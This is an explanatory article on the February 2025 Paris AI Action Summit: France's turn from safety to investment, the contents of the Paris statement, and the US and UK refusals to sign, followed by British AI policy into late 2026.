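France moved the summit series away from safety because it saw AI mainly as an economic opportunity and suspected that talk of extreme risks helped the large American companies. It had decided to do this by July 2024, months before Donald Trump won the US election. The summit ended with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that barely mentioned severe risks. The US gave no official reason for refusing to sign, but reportedly objected to some of the wording. The UK said the text was too vague and too weak on national security. Several prominent safety advocates also disliked the statement.

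### What France wanted

Pouget (2024) described the French position in July 2024 in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*. The French government's appointed AI commission, whose co-chair Anne Bouverot went on to organise the summit, largely dismissed the risks of frontier models as hype. It also suggested that others were using those risks to justify barriers that would keep newcomers out of the market. One of its examples was a US executive order that required American computing providers to tell the government when foreigners trained powerful models on their machines. The commission saw this as an attempt to slow foreign competitors and spy on them, although the order also required American AI companies to report to the government.

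France had its own competitor to protect, the start-up Mistral, and had nearly stopped the EU's AI Act from passing by trying to weaken its rules for powerful models. This is a reason to be wary of the commission's argument but doesn't refute it, since costly rules can favour companies that are already rich. The commission did worry about the concentration of power over AI, lost jobs and the erasure of languages and cultures.

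Bouverot was already using the name "AI Action Summit" in a July 2024 podcast interview (Audioboom, 2024). *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) quotes her explanation of the change. She said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so holds people back, and that after two summits the organisers wanted to show that "you're not just meeting to meet".

### More guests and more money

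The organisers chose five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. India co-chaired the summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. This size made agreement much harder to reach but suited France's aim of attracting investors.

In that respect the summit was a success. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, added €50 billion of public money to the €150 billion that companies had pledged for AI in Europe. Macron told the audience that France had no need to "drill, baby, drill", Trump's slogan for oil production, because its electricity was ready. His own version was "plug, baby, plug". He also promised that Europe would simplify its rules.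 DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) quotes him as saying that "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world".

Shortly before the summit, Yoshua Bengio's team published the scientific report that governments had requested at Bletchley. It should have been a centrepiece, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended and wrote about the summit for RUSI, recalled that the organisers gave it a back room. Companies and researchers presented their work on safety frameworks and security threats at events they had hastily arranged themselves in hotels around Paris. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, also writing for RUSI, noted banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Malay Mail (2025) reported that the Trump administration did not send the US AI Safety Institute.

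Safety work continued around the summit. France announced its own institute, INESIA, a week beforehand, and China presented a new body as its answer to calls for a Chinese one. Bengio spoke at many of the side events. But researchers could already talk to one another at conferences, and in Paris they mostly lost the audience of national leaders that the earlier summits had given them.

### What the Paris statement contains

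The full text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, is short. The signatories affirm six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- making it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that benefit workers and labour markets
- making it sustainable "for people and the planet"
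- strengthening international cooperation on governance

The practical measures are fewer. Founding members launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, such as shared data and technical help for poorer countries. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and called for a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs.

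On safety, the statement's signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep addressing AI's risks to the reliability of information and to continue work on transparency. The statement doesn't mention biological weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of human control or government testing of models. Knott pointed out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that it doesn't mention Bengio's report either. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds in time for Paris, but the statement doesn't mention thresholds.

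The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, including China, India, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria and Ukraine, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. Other accounts give 61 signatories, and the French hosts expected more countries to join after the summit closed. Saudi Arabia, which signed the Bletchley Declaration, is also missing from the Canadian list, though its absence drew far less attention than those of the US and the UK.

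Governments knew in advance roughly what they would be asked to sign. Transformer's *Leaked*, published the week before the summit, reproduces a draft dated 30 January that is almost identical to the final text. EU governments had approved the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Any objections the Americans and British raised in the last days changed almost nothing in the text.

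### The American refusal

Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) has the transcript. He said his subject was AI's opportunities and that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit. He made four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers.

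Part of Vance's case against heavy regulation was that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies that already dominate it. He gave the GDPR as an example, saying that small firms must either pay endless compliance costs or risk massive fines, and that some block European users instead. He contrasted this with the open regulatory environment in the US, which he expected to attract over half of the roughly $700 billion that the world would spend on AI in 2028.

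The French commission had made much the same argument about incumbents, but with American companies in mind. The argument is weaker against laws that exempt small firms, as California's later did by placing its main duties on large frontier developers. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, accepted that large companies may call for safety rules that protect their own position. But they said that anyone serious about market fairness would also have to act against the dominance of a few big companies, and they doubted that the Trump administration would.

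Vance's speech doesn't explain the refusal well, because the Paris statement doesn't regulate anything and includes two of his own concerns, market concentration and the welfare of workers. The reported objections to the statement's language are more convincing. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cites Politico's report that the US had objected to wording that called for "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. CSIS adds that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on diversity and multilateral cooperation. This language conflicted with the new administration's domestic politics, and "sustainable" also conflicted with Vance's complaint that allies were driving reliable power off their grids.

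According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported on the first day that the US had insisted the text leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) lists the same three objections. The January draft already left out existential risk, but the final text kept the other two subjects. France apparently chose to keep the text that dozens of governments had accepted rather than rewrite it for one that might not sign anyway.

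Vance also warned against technology deals with authoritarian governments while China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat a few yards away. China, the main US rival in AI, signed the statement, which Washington considered ideological.

### The British refusal

LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), a Press Association report, quotes a Downing Street spokesman who said the UK did not sign because the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". He denied that Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US." The government also said it was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a Guardian report.

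Many people doubted this. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data told Computer Weekly that it was unclear whether Britain objected to any particular part of the text or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Heise online cited reports that the British government didn't want to oppose the US and saw little point in a joint declaration without the leading AI nation. Tasioulas and colleagues attributed the decision partly to alignment with the US and partly to Britain's existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

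Britain's stated criticisms are accurate. The statement never mentions national security, and its passage on governance mostly lists work under way elsewhere. Britain had no obvious objection to the words that reportedly offended the Americans. It had co-hosted the Seoul summit, whose declaration has "inclusive" in its title, and in Paris it joined a coalition for sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity.

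But governments rarely refuse to sign a diplomatic statement that commits nobody to anything just because the text is weak. Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea all had safety institutes and had worked with Britain on testing, and they all signed. Britain had more to lose than they did from a public split with Washington, because its institute depended on access to American models. Most likely, the British government thought the text was poor but would have signed it if the US had, though no published document proves this. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft said "effectively nothing except for platitudes", and that if the US declined to sign it, Britain should strongly consider declining too.

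Campos and Touzet thought Britain's refusal to sign could mean it was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley, but the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought Britain risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI.

### Why it was not a "safety declaration"

The declaration that the US and UK refused to sign contained no promises to make AI safer, and the Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign it. Semafor's headline, *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), is misleading because readers would assume that the two governments had rejected such promises and that people concerned about safety wanted them to sign.

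*'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, that institute's president, who called the declaration weak and said that "this weakness led countries not to sign". That may be partly true of Britain, but it is hard to believe of the US, which reportedly wanted existential risk kept out. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In Anthropic's statement, he asked governments to enforce transparency about the companies' safety plans and to help measure dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

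People who worried about more immediate harms were also dissatisfied with the text. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that it did not adequately address real-world harms. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, said that words like "sustainable" and "inclusive" mean nothing unless the signatories agree on definitions. She said that on fundamental rights, the signatories had "just committed to talking more".

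Others welcomed the change of direction. Tasioulas and colleagues were glad to see less talk of existential threats and more of human rights, sustainability and work. Mike Bracken, of the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that the statement mattered much less than the institutions the summit had created, particularly the sustainability coalition and Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest. He has a point, since an organisation with money can do things that a declaration cannot. But neither body was set up to test frontier models or deal with a dangerous one, so they could not replace the work the earlier summits had begun.

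### British policy after Paris

After Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, the US renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Rachovitsa argues in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that more than the names changed. Security covers attacks and malicious people, whereas safety also includes accidents and unintended harm to individuals and society. The British institute removed references to "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public material, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, questioned whether its staff should study bias or freedom of expression.

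Rachovitsa concludes that Britain turned away from AI safety to align itself with the US. That is fair for bias and discrimination, but less fair for the extreme risks that Bletchley focused on. Kyle said, in a remark Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes, that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and the institute kept testing frontier models. Britain also stayed in the international network of institutes and helped lead its second and third joint testing exercises, which the US skipped. Britain and the US did propose renaming the network. The other members refused at first, but the network has since dropped "safety" from its name too.

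The summits also continued, although some European officials had told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to them. India hosted the next one in 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against trying to steer it back to Bletchley's goals. He expected a meeting that tried to cover economic growth, inclusion and extreme risk all at once to produce only watered-down results, and wanted a separate process for the most advanced models. Campos and Touzet suggested keeping the summits but dividing them into two tracks, one for frontier AI.

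Britain returned to the subject of control on 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. These subjects are much closer to the "harder questions" that Downing Street had found missing in Paris. The G20 includes China and the US, so Burnham will need the agreement of a US government that would not sign even the Paris statement.
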